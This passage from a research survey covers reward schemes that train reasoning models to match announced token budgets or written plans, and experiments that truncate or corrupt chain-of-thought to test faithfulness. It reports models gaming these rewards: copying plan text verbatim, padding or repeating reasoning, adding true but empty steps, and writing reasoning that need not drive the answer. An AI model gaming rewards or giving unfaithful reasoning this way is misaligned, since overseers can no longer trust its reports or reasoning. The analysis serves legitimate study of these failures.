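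Answers did not lengthen in the same way on the other two tests. On MATH500, the match term left length almost unchanged and accuracy rose by 1.7 points. On AIME, it cut length by more than half and accuracy fell by 4.4 points, a difference of four answers out of 90 over three runs, which could be chance. AIME answers were almost nine times as long as GSM8K answers without the match term, but about twice as long with it. A model that favours middling lengths because it can hit them reliably would narrow the gap in this way, though the lengths alone cannot confirm that explanation.

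In contrast, a case study by Li and colleagues found less filler after training that combined a match term with other pressures. They compared the finished SelfBudgeter with the original model on 381 GSM8K problems that both got right and where SelfBudgeter's response was under 70 per cent as long. They attribute 96 per cent of the reductions to the loss of conversational filler such as "Hmm, okay" and "Let me check", and 4 per cent to a more efficient method. The match term may have contributed little, since the table shows that training for format and correctness alone shortened GSM8K answers just as much.

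The case study judges what is "filler" by how the text reads, and one of its printed examples shows that this can be misleading. Two aquariums hold 4 and 32 snails, the difference in snails is twice the total number of fish, and both aquariums hold the same number of fish. The right answer is 7 fish in each. SelfBudgeter answered 14 and rechecked its work several times without noticing that 14 in each aquarium makes 28 fish, and that twice 28 is 56, not the actual difference of 28. The original model's longer, rambling response also tried 14, but it found the mismatch and rejected that answer, even though both responses are full of similar phrases about checking.

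### Budgets taken from past successes

In *LAPO* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the training software sets the token budget, rather than the user or the model. In the first training stage, the model attempts each problem several times and the software records the median length of its correct solutions. The reward in this stage favours correct solutions whose length falls between the 30th and 70th percentiles. In the second stage, the software inserts the sentence "I will answer the question with n tokens" at the start of the model's reasoning, with the recorded median as *n*. A correct answer then earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.7, which shrinks along a bell curve as the length moves away from *n*. A wrong answer earns no bonus.

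The sentence is written in the first person, but the software supplies it as part of the prompt. The reward can therefore change what the model does after an announcement, P(e | q, a), but not the announcement itself. The number is still a reasonable forecast from the start, because it comes from the model's own record on that problem. The model cannot inflate the number for solved problems, because the software can lower the recorded length during the second stage but never raise it. A two-sided curve centred on a median still rewards some lengthening, because about half of the successful solutions used to compute the median were shorter than it.

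On the stronger of two starting models, average accuracy over four maths tests rose from 62.5 to 64.8 per cent while average length fell from 6,229 to 3,832 tokens. Training for accuracy alone reached 63.9 per cent with 4,696 tokens, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the shortening. A version that kept the second-stage reward but omitted the announcement reached 63.6 per cent with 4,088 tokens. The announcement seems to have raised accuracy by about one percentage point and cut length by about 250 tokens, a modest gain that depends partly on a test with only 30 problems.

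Wu and colleagues argue that the wording and position of the sentence made the budget part of the model's own plan. As evidence, they report that the finished model wrote about 2,300 tokens whether the prompt asked for 500 or 3,500. A version trained with the sentence before the reasoning, where an instruction would go, wrote 1,247 and 2,821 tokens, respectively. A simpler reading is that each model had learned to respond to a number in the place where training had put one. Changing the number inside the reasoning block would help decide between these readings.

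### Repetition and fixed caps

Some length rewards lead models to repeat themselves even without an announced budget. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used a reward that favours short right answers over long ones and penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, so that a model likely to fail would think for longer. After enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating text instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively", which they used as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent. A penalty on repeated word sequences reduced the problem, and it worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole response.

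SelfBudgeter's match formula derives from this reward and still favors long wrong answers. A wrong answer can gain up to half a point by running past its budget to the far edge of the tolerance. On problems the model never solves, the training signal comes entirely from differences in match and budget. Yeo and colleagues show what a model may do in that situation, though their model had no budget to match.

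A length limit alone can also change how a model reasons. Reinforcement learning usually stops each response at a fixed number of tokens to save computing time, and any response cut off before reaching an answer scores zero. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and no stated budget. On AIME problems with the same cap, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 percentage points, largely because the original seldom finished in time. With 64,000 tokens available, the trained model scored 30.2 points lower than the original. It still reasoned briefly, averaging about 5,000 tokens per response, compared with 27,000 for the original.

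L1 and LAPO both trained with caps of about 4,000 tokens, so their outputs may have become shorter partly because of the cap rather than the length reward. Outputs also became much shorter in LAPO's accuracy-only comparison, which had the same cap but no length reward.

Zavidnyi and colleagues then tried to make the capped model use more tokens. Each time it finished, they deleted its final answer, added the word "Wait" and had it continue, up to four times. This added about 2,600 tokens per problem. With 64,000 tokens available, accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on a science test and 5 on a coding test. A budget that forces a model to write more could have similarly mixed effects.

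### Rewarding only the forecast

*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (Kim, Jang and Yang, 2025) uses a reward to train a model to predict features of its own solutions to maths problems. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions from one prompt and 8 forecasts from another. Each forecast states what share of the solutions will be correct, how long a correct solution will be and which mathematical ideas it will use. The software scores each forecast against the 16 solutions, but it rewards the solutions only for being correct, not for matching the forecasts.

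The difficulty score is 0.01 raised to the power of the error, so a forecast that is off by 15 percentage points scores about 0.5. The length score is 1 if the predicted length falls between those of the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise. An idea counts in the forecast's favour if it appears in more correct solutions than incorrect ones.

The model isn't rewarded for making its solution match the forecast, and it doesn't see the forecast while solving, so there is no incentive to pad the solution. In Oesterheld and colleagues' terms, training adjusts the prediction while holding the outcome fixed, which favours honest forecasts. However, the same parameters produce both forecasts and solutions, so learning to forecast can still change how the model solves problems.

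Training with forecasts seems to have improved accuracy. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 49.5 per cent over six maths tests, compared with 42.5 per cent for the same model trained without forecasts. For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the gains were 4.5 and 3.8 points. The forecasts made up 15.5 per cent of the text that the model wrote in training, but the advantage remained when Kim and colleagues compared models after equal training time. Accuracy climbed fastest just as the forecasts of difficulty began to match the results, which suggests a link but doesn't show that one caused the other.

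A faster variant drops this separation. After 80 training steps, the model makes its forecast before it solves the problem, and the software stops any solution that runs too far past the predicted length. A forecast can now affect its own outcome, because one that is too low cuts off longer solutions that might have been right. This variant saves computing time but slightly reduces accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also used the forecast ideas as hints, which comes closer to announcing a plan. Adding them to the problem made no difference on average to the 8-billion-parameter model that had produced them. A separately trained model of the same size, which had not been trained to forecast, improved from 51.2 to 54.1 per cent. A list of methods given at the start can therefore guide a model's solution. The gain may be inflated, though, because the researchers picked ideas with high scores, and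 those scores depend on which solutions were right.

### Same length, different content

Researchers have also counted certain kinds of words to find out what changes besides length. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. Wu and colleagues found that when a model learned to write less, words of self-correction and exploration became much rarer, while words that set up the problem or draw conclusions held steady. They conclude that the training removed redundant checks. Since accuracy rose slightly, few of the missing checks can have mattered on those tests. The counts don't show which ones did, and the aquarium problem shows that the same phrases can introduce either a useful check or an empty one.

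Why reasoning is short matters, as well as how short it is. Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned models on two kinds of short worked examples. Models trained on naturally short examples could still benefit from more tokens later, but models trained on examples that the researchers had artificially shortened could not. Average length would not reveal this difference, since both kinds of examples are short.

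In one problem from Aggarwal and Welleck, the model had to find the largest possible real part of an expression with complex numbers. Given 512 tokens, it set up the calculation properly but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which is 100,000 too high, and answered 625.6. Given 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right and reached the correct answer, 540. The larger budget may have prevented the error, or the model may have happened to add correctly on that attempt. Running the problem many times at each budget would show how often the error occurs. Cutting the longer response off just after the correct sum, and having the model answer from there, would show whether it needed the text that followed.

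## Training experiments with written plans

A written plan is harder to score than a token budget. Software can count tokens, but researchers who want to reward a model for following its plan must first decide what following it means. Some have counted the words that the plan and the output share, and others have asked a second model to judge. A model can score well on either measure without doing the planned work.

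### Scoring shared words

Qian and colleagues counted shared words. Before each search of Wikipedia, their agent writes a thought, which the software compares with the planned sub-question using a measure called F1:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in sub-question + words in thought)

It then averages the overlap over all the steps. The plan reward is 1 if this average is above 0.25, and otherwise equals the average. The table shows this calculation for a plan with a single 10-word sub-question.

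| Thought | Overlap | Plan reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy of the sub-question | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50 words, 8 of them shared | 0.27 | 1 |
| 100 words, 10 of them shared | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 words on another subject, sharing "who", "was" and "in" | 0.30 | 1 |

The verbatim copy and the 50-word thought earn the same reward with the threshold, but without it the copy would earn almost four times as much. The measure still favours short thoughts over long ones, and a few common words can raise a short thought above the threshold. Because the threshold applies to the average, a model with a three-step plan could copy one sub-question, ignore the other two and still earn the full reward.

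The plan reward counts only when the answer is completely wrong. If *A* is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, *F* is a score for using the right format and *P* is the plan reward, then

R = A if A > 0, and R = 0.1F + 0.1P if A = 0

Qian and colleagues did this so that the extra rewards would not interfere with training on answers that were already at least partly right. As a result, a model that answers correctly earns no extra reward for making its thoughts appear to fit the plan.

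*ParaAgent* (2026) trains a model to use software tools. It scores each phase of planned work partly on how well the execution matches the plan, then multiplies that score by the answer's reward. The model therefore gets no credit for following the plan if its answer fails, but when the answer is right, it can still gain by fitting its work to the plan.

### The copying collapse

Qian and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a model with 3 billion parameters, without the threshold, so that the plan reward was the average overlap. Training collapsed around step 90. The model was copying its plan word for word into its thoughts, and its training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. With the threshold, training stayed stable.

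The way GRPO compares responses may explain why copying took over, even though it could earn at most 0.1 and a right answer earns 1. Suppose all five responses in a group are wrong but correctly formatted, and four have an overlap of 0.3 while the fifth is a verbatim copy. The four earn 0.13 each and the copy earns 0.20. GRPO scores each reward relative to the group's average and spread, which gives the copy a score of 2. A single right answer among four responses that earn nothing also scores 2. Training can therefore push the model towards copying on hard questions as strongly as it pushes it towards right answers on other questions. With the threshold, all five responses earn 0.20, so training no longer favours the copy.

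Copying was probably not the only problem. A wrong answer with perfect copying and perfect format earns 0.2, so a training score of 0.1 suggests that the model was also failing to follow the format. Other runs collapsed even with the threshold in place. When Qian and colleagues trained the same model to plan before it had learned to summarise search results, its score rose to 0.55 and then fell to 0.10. So the evidence of copying comes from the text the model wrote, not from the falling score alone.

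The threshold stopped the collapse, but the model still restated its sub-questions in its thoughts. Qian and colleagues print one successful response in full. It answers a question about who built the ship used by the leader of the first team to cross Greenland's interior. The first sub-question is to identify that leader, and the first thought repeats this sentence with "First, I need to" in front, an overlap of 0.89. Over the three steps, the overlap averages about 0.71, nearly three times the threshold. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it tells the model to say which step it is addressing.

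The second thought is that the model must now find the name of Fridtjof Nansen's ship. This repeats the summary just before it, which already named Nansen and listed his ship as the next step. The thought may well be filler, but it gets the full score for following the plan.

*Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) trains a model that researches a question along several branches and then writes a report. Part of the reward is the share of each branch's words that appear in the report, which the paper treats as a sign that the model is using its findings. However, the model could raise that share just as well by pasting the findings into the report.

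### What the plan reward added

The same reward also seems to have improved answers. Qian and colleagues measured accuracy on four sets of multi-hop questions, which require the model to find several facts in sequence. Removing the plan reward lowered average accuracy from 0.370 to 0.353 for Qwen2.5-3B-Base and from 0.369 to 0.344 for the instruction-tuned version. Accuracy fell on all four sets for both models. The models wrote plans with or without the reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of rewarding them for matching those plans.

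The plan reward accounted for less than half of the base model's improvement. The model scored 0.326 after training on worked examples and 0.353 after reinforcement learning without the plan reward.

One of the paper's cases shows how a plan can help. The question was which club the 2007 winner of the Ballon d'Or, football's award for the best player, played for in 2012. An agent without a plan searched for both parts of the question in a single query, retrieved pages about the 2011 and 2012 awards and answered "Lionel Messi". The planning agent first found that Kaká had won in 2007, then searched for his club. A reward for following the sub-questions might strengthen this habit. It might also help by giving the model something to learn from on questions it always gets wrong, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish between these two effects.

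Requiring a closer match did not improve accuracy. The base model's accuracy was 0.365 with the threshold at 0.5 and 0.352 at 0.75, the latter about the same as with no plan reward. A loose match seems to have been enough to keep the model on its sub-questions, and the stricter thresholds rewarded it for repeating more of the sub-questions' words.

Most models could not learn to plan from this reward alone. Before it had seen any worked examples, the instruction-tuned model was asked who sings a particular song, and it planned first to find who sings it and then to identify the singer. It then omitted its thoughts, sent the same query twice and gave a name that appeared in none of the passages it had retrieved. Qian and colleagues avoided such failures by first training each model on 4,500 successful responses from the one small model that had learned to plan by reinforcement learning.

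### Scoring a plan by its results

Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Then Action*, judge a plan by whether it works rather than by its wording. For each maths problem, the model writes several plans and then several solutions from each plan. A plan's score depends on how many of its solutions reach the right answer compared with the other plans' solutions. Each solution then earns one reward for being right, another for its format, and half of its plan's score.

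A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on four maths tests after this training. Without the plan score it averaged 54.6 per cent, slightly less than the 54.8 per cent from ordinary GRPO without plans. Writing plans therefore helped only when the reward depended on their quality. A stronger model with 8 billion parameters gained much less, averaging 79.1 per cent compared with 78.6 per cent from ordinary GRPO. Raising the weight on the plan score from 0.5 to 0.9 removed nearly all of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain.

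Unlike word overlap, this method tests whether a plan makes success more likely. But nothing in the reward checks that the solutions follow the plan, and Dou and colleagues adjusted the prompt to encourage the model to correct itself when a plan is flawed. That is sensible if the aim is correct answers, though it also means that a plan can score well even when the solutions depart from it, and that a vague plan loses no reward on problems the model would solve anyway.

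The model could also solve the problem inside the plan. A "plan" that contained the finished calculation would very reliably lead to right answers, and the solution after it would add little.

Wang and Zhang (2026) guard against a version of this problem in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*. Their model writes a "preplan" that analyses the problem, then a plan, then the solution. In a good preplan for 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, the model would identify the type of equation, suggest factoring and warn that each factor yields a family of solutions. A second model scores how well the plan follows from the preplan and is instructed to ignore the plan's quality.

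Wang and Zhang warn that the model could earn this reward by writing the derivation into the preplan, which would then match trivially. They therefore penalise preplans that show signs of calculation or give away the answer. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the model repeated text from the announcement in its reasoning, whereas here it would put the solution in the announcement. In both cases the match improves, but the announcement no longer guides anything.

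### Comparing with a reference plan

The reward in Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalRAG*, depends on a reference plan that a teacher model wrote in advance. The software treats each plan as a graph, in which the points are sub-questions and the links show which ones depend on earlier answers. It counts the changes needed to turn the model's graph into the reference graph and computes

structure score = exp(−changes / (points + links in the reference))

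Suppose the reference plan is a chain of three sub-questions joined by two links. A plan that omits the last sub-question and its link is missing two of the five parts, so it scores exp(−2/5), or 0.67. A second score compares the meaning of the matched sub-questions, and a third compares the model's answers to them with the reference answers. These scores count for less towards the end of training, when the reward depends almost entirely on the final answer.

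The score for sub-answers, which checks whether each step produced the right result, mattered most. Removing it cut average accuracy on five question sets from 27.3 to 23.2 per cent. Removing the score for the plan's meaning cut accuracy to 25.2 per cent, and removing the score for its structure cut it to 26.0 per cent.

None of the three scores directly compares the model's work with its own plan. Luo and colleagues left the searching unscored so that the model could explore. A model that can already produce the final answer could therefore fill in the sub-answers from memory, run searches that contribute nothing, and still get full marks. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that training the model to imitate the teacher favours one breakdown of a question when several may be good, and that the model can't revise a bad plan when its searches fail.

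### Judging whether thought and action agree

In robotics, the announcement may cover only the next action. In *Robix*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes in camera images, writes a thought and issues one command, such as "put the milk into the carton", for a lower-level controller to carry out. Before reinforcement learning, the model sometimes issued commands that contradicted its thoughts. In one case it correctly wrote that a tissue belonged in the bin, but then issued a command about a paper cup.

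Fang and colleagues had another language model read each thought and command, and penalised the robot model when the two were inconsistent. They told this judge to report an inconsistency only if the thought was completely unreasonable or could not possibly agree with the command. A vague thought such as "I should keep clearing the table" fits almost any command, so it is less likely to be penalised than a specific one.

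*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) discourages vagueness more strongly. Its agent operates a phone, and a set of rules compares each thought with the tap, swipe or typing that follows. A clear contradiction can score as low as 0 and a clear match as high as 1, while a thought too vague to check scores about 0.5. If a model's specific thoughts match its actions with probability *p*, and each scores either 0 or 1, their average score is *p*. Specific thoughts then score higher on average than vague ones if they match more than half the time.

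Reinforcement learning raised the smaller Robix model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 77.1 to 85.4 per cent, but lowered it from 84.2 to 78.6 per cent on tasks where users interrupted the robot with a new instruction. The larger model improved on both kinds of task. The training also rewarded correct actions and included general visual puzzles, so these results don't show what the consistency reward contributed.

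Agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its action also doesn't show which came first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses a stricter consistency reward, which also compares a robot's stated justification with its movement. The paper concludes that such checks filter out unfaithful reasoning but cannot verify the model's underlying computation. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), adds more generally that a scorer given only the text cannot tell genuine reasoning from post-hoc reasoning.

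The judge can also be unreliable. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested how well models judge records of agents' work. When a user had changed the request partway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that completed its original plan. A matching reward based on such a judge would train agents to ignore such changes. The judges also gave credit for unnecessary tool calls and for retries that had no chance of working.

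In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), average accuracy fell from 54.9 to 51.5 per cent when a general language model replaced a scorer trained specifically to evaluate reasoning, although both used the same scoring guide. The paper suggests that the general model scored fluent reasoning too highly when it missed subtle requirements.

### Correct steps that add nothing

Checking each step for truth does not ensure that the steps are useful. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models, which wrote no plan, to answer questions about a passage. When the answer was right, each sentence of the reasoning earned 1 if the passage supported it and −1 if it did not. This led the model to write sentences that were correct but added no information, which Nie and colleagues call reward hacking.

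They responded by penalizing repetition. A correct sentence that means nearly the same as an earlier one earns 0.8 instead of 1 for the first repeat, 0.6 for the second, and so on down to zero. A true but irrelevant fact from the passage still earns the full 1 if the model has not already mentioned it.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing this penalty lowered accuracy only from 62.3 to 61.1 per cent. Removing a separate penalty on repeated word sequences lowered it to 54.7 per cent, so repetition seems to have been the bigger problem. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes similar behaviour in mathematics, where models add correct but unnecessary steps to get a higher score, without getting more answers right.

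A reward that counted completed plan steps would have the same weakness, because a model could announce many easy steps and complete them all. Qian and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the steps, so a longer plan earns no more than a short one. Their reward doesn't depend on whether a step was worth planning, as the two-step search for one singer shows.

### Whether the answer needs the reasoning

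Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model, the bigger version of Robix, has 32 billion. Apart from the work on robots, phones and software tools, the tasks were mainly questions and maths problems with known answers. These results don't show whether larger models would be better at following a plan's meaning instead of its wording, or better at satisfying a judge.

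The experiments on plans also lack a basic test of whether the answer depends on the reasoning that the reward shaped. In the Greenland example, researchers could replace each thought with an unrelated sentence of the same length and let the agent continue from there. If it sent the same queries and reached the same answer, the content of the thoughts made no difference. If its searches changed, the restated sub-questions were influencing them, perhaps as reminders.

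*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model that can either act or hold back, and rewarded it when disturbing its written reasoning changed its behaviour. The reward was meant to make behaviour depend more on the reasoning, but it did not measurably increase that dependence or improve faithfulness. The paper attributes this to the model's behaviour depending mostly on whether any reasoning was present, and much less on its content. A model can earn such a reward by relying on the presence of text, whatever the text contains.

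*Why2Speak* also repeated its accuracy-only training from three random starting points, and the results varied more between those runs than between the different rewards. Qian and colleagues' gains of 0.017 and 0.025 are small enough to need repeated runs too.

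## Experiments that cut short, corrupt or reorder the written reasoning

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it by altering that reasoning and asking for the answer again. They can cut the text short, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete it. If the model gives the same answer as after the full text, it did not need the missing part. Researchers can also introduce errors into the text, for instance by changing some of the numbers. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the altered part being right.

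Both tests have limitations. When the reasoning is cut short, the added phrase prompts the model to answer when it might otherwise have continued comparing alternatives. When the reasoning is corrupted, the answer can stay the same because the model corrected the error or because the right number also appears elsewhere in the text.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced two tests, one that cuts off a model's reasoning after each sentence and one that inserts a mistake into it. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems.

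The models in the experiments below announced no plan or budget and received no reward for matching one, so the results show how much unneeded text models write without that incentive.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning of three open models after every sentence. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. The problems came from two maths tests, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. At each cut, the researchers forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, *p*, which is the probability it gave to its favourite answer. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence *i* that brings the largest rise in confidence:

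i\* = the sentence i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Suppose confidence starts at 0.30 and is 0.35, 0.33, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95 after each of the first five sentences. The third sentence is the boundary, because it adds 0.59 and no other sentence adds more than 0.05.

Whenever confidence rises during reasoning, one rise must be the largest, so finding a boundary proves little. The boundary's significance depends on how much larger that rise is than the others and how confidence changes afterwards. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On all four tests, confidence after the boundary stayed closer to its final level than to its level without any reasoning.

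Gemma's answer settled after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning tokens, depending on the test, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43 to 68 per cent. The settling point depended more on the model than on the test. Much of the text after that point looks like careful thought, with hedges, rechecks and challenges to the answer.

The text before the boundary contributed more. In many cases gpt-oss-20b first became confident of a different answer and then dropped it. Reasoning that contained such a guess averaged 688 tokens, against 306 when the model went straight to its final answer. When the model retried the same maths problem, it tended to make the same wrong guesses, which suggests that they are part of how it works on the problem.

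*How Language Models Fail* (2026) tracked uncertainty from token to token and found a commitment point on the science questions in a larger Gemma 4 model but not in Qwen3.5-9B.

Scalena and colleagues also left out a good deal of reasoning. They dropped cases in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The whole text may have been filler in those cases, so their figures are probably too low for easy questions. They also dropped cases in which reasoning raised the probability of the right answer by less than 0.5. In some of these, the model must have stayed unsure to the end, and the late text may have mattered more.

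### Damage before and after the boundary

The same researchers then corrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems by shifting some of the numbers up or down by 1 to 5. They either kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in it, or kept the full text and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same.

| Share of numbers altered | Damage before the boundary | Damage after the boundary |
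|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The answer clearly depends more on the earlier text, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers damaged the early text, they also deleted the later text, so the model could not recover the right numbers from it. When they damaged the later text, they left the early text intact, which was enough by itself to produce the answer. A third condition, with a damaged beginning and an intact ending, would separate the effect of the damage from the effect of the deletion. If more than 61 per cent of answers then survived, that would show that the model can recover the right numbers from the later text.

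Deleting everything after the boundary changed none of the answers, but altering half the numbers there changed 28 per cent of them. A model can evidently reach the same answer without a passage, yet change its answer when the passage contains errors. If a model pads its reasoning with a needless recheck, an arithmetic slip there could therefore spoil an answer that was already right.

Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless, since it might have uses that a test of the final answer cannot detect. It might help the model in later turns of a conversation or serve some purpose in training, such as earning a reward. Padding written to reach an announced length would be an example.

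### An agent choosing its next move

An agent makes many small decisions instead of giving one answer. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it wrote some reasoning and then chose to go left, right, up or down. The researchers cut off the reasoning for 1,276 of these decisions at a total of about 98,000 points, and forced the model to choose a move at each point.

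They counted a preference as settled from the earliest point after which the forced move stayed the same until the end. The median settling point was 49 per cent through the reasoning. For 753 of the decisions, they could also identify where the text committed to a move. The preference had settled before that commitment in all but one of them, by a median of 523 tokens.

The model does not seem to have decided on its move before it began reasoning, because its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 expected from random guessing, and 0.92 over the last quarter. Some of the six changes may be noise, because a forced choice among four moves produces a favourite even when the model barely prefers one.

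Okcu and colleagues describe this settling as gradual, while Scalena and colleagues found an abrupt jump in the same model. The two studies used different tasks and measures. The last change of preference and the largest rise in confidence can occur at different points.

Even when part of the reasoning did not change a decision, different text could have. Okcu and colleagues took the maze position from one decision and attached reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave that different move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in the position only 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The forced move switched in every case where the model's eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence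 changed the move in about 10 per cent of cases. So the model was still responding to the content of the text, and the second half of the reasoning usually did not change the move because it happened to agree with it.

### Early answers and poor reasoning

Text written after an answer has settled also tends to contain more mistakes. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, made models answer at eleven evenly spaced points in their reasoning and measured how often those answers matched the final one. If agreement did not clearly rise, they called the reasoning prematurely confident. In two models with 32 billion parameters, such reasoning contained 0.47 logical flaws per response on commonsense questions, compared with 0.17 when confidence had built up. On graduate-level science questions the gap was much smaller, 2.78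 against 2.50.

Another language model counted the flaws, and it may have made mistakes. Gai and colleagues give an example they call a contradiction. In it, the question is which idea a man named James might *not* like, the reasoning includes the remark that he would probably favour a "control model", and the answer is "manual". At least as quoted, the remark and the answer are consistent.

They also watched early commitment develop during training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an equation that equals a target. At some points in training, the model stopped writing reasoning and gave only the equation. When the researchers told this version to write out its reasoning, it solved 59 of 100 problems, while a version that had kept reasoning throughout solved 98. The checker found 169 flaws in the reasoning written on request and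 2 in the other version's.

An announced budget that is too large similarly calls for reasoning the model would not otherwise write. The comparison is loose, because the request to think aloud was also an unfamiliar prompt for that model. Still, it suggests that reasoning a model writes only on demand can be much poorer than reasoning it writes by default.

Gai and colleagues then rewarded models for having low confidence in the right answer early in the reasoning and high confidence late in it. On hard Countdown problems, accuracy was 42 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a matching reward, this reward depends on whether the text moves the model towards its answer. A model might still learn to earn it by delaying the decisive step, with filler before the answer instead of after it.

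### The case for late checking

Much of the text that these tests label as unneeded is the model rechecking an answer it has already reached. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this rechecking in eight reasoning models on five maths tests. They marked each point where the text reached a possible answer and counted everything after the first such point as reflection. Over 90 per cent of reflections repeated the same answer, and usually less than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

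Checks made during the reasoning seem to have more effect than checks of a finished answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted about 19 checks during the reasoning per response and 6 of a finished answer. When a check during the reasoning led to a correction, the corrected step was more likely than the original to be right and to be used in reaching a correct answer.

A gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points is small for the number of tokens used, but a model cannot predict which checks will find an error. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 first answers wrong, and a 300-token check at the end of each response corrects two of them. In the other 98 responses the check is filler, because deleting it would not change the answer. Deleting it from all 100 would save 30,000 tokens but lose two right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer is.

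Tests that cut the reasoning short are bound to make late checks look bad. When a check finds an error and changes the answer, the final answer settles only at that point, so the check counts as part of the useful reasoning that led to it. The text after the answer settles therefore contains only checks that found nothing.

The later text also has more influence where it is most needed. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cut the reasoning off partway through and let the model write a new ending instead of forcing an immediate answer. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones. Kang and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared, which saved 24.5 per cent of the tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

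Rechecking may also be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on worked solutions that stopped at either the first or the sixth statement of the right answer, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on the solutions with more rechecking made the models about 4 points more accurate. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from the models' own reflections. Rechecking that didn't change the answer in a training example still taught the models to solve problems better, perhaps by showing several routes to the same result.

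### Deciding first and reasoning afterwards

Researchers can also ask the model for its decision before its reasons. The decision is then a kind of announcement, and the reasons written after it cannot have produced it.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned before deciding chose the larger group more often. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), they averaged 0.79, compared with 0.64 for models that decided first.

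Reasons written after the decision also appealed more to outcomes, such as how much someone might contribute in future, and less to duties and fairness. Across models, the kinds of reasons given before the decision correlated strongly with how often the model saved the larger group, while the kinds given afterwards correlated more weakly. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning before a decision is more faithful, though they say they cannot establish causality. Some of the shift in reasons could occur even if the later reasons were faithful, since models that decide first make different decisions, which may call for different reasons.

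If a plan already contained the answer, the model would likewise write everything after it to fit that answer. This is the practical argument for penalizing preplans that give the answer away, as Wang and Zhang did.

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it may already lean towards one answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters favoured an answer before writing anything. On commonsense questions, when a model strongly preferred an answer, its reasoning tended to be shorter, to support that answer and to give fewer grounds for rejecting the others. Easy questions would produce the same pattern, because a model that knows the answer has little to discuss, but models that were confident in a wrong answer also tended to stay wrong. Reasoning lowered Mistral-7B's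 accuracy on the commonsense questions from 71.1 to 69.0 per cent, but raised it from 21.7 to 34.3 per cent on the algebra set where Lanham and colleagues had found the greatest dependence on reasoning.

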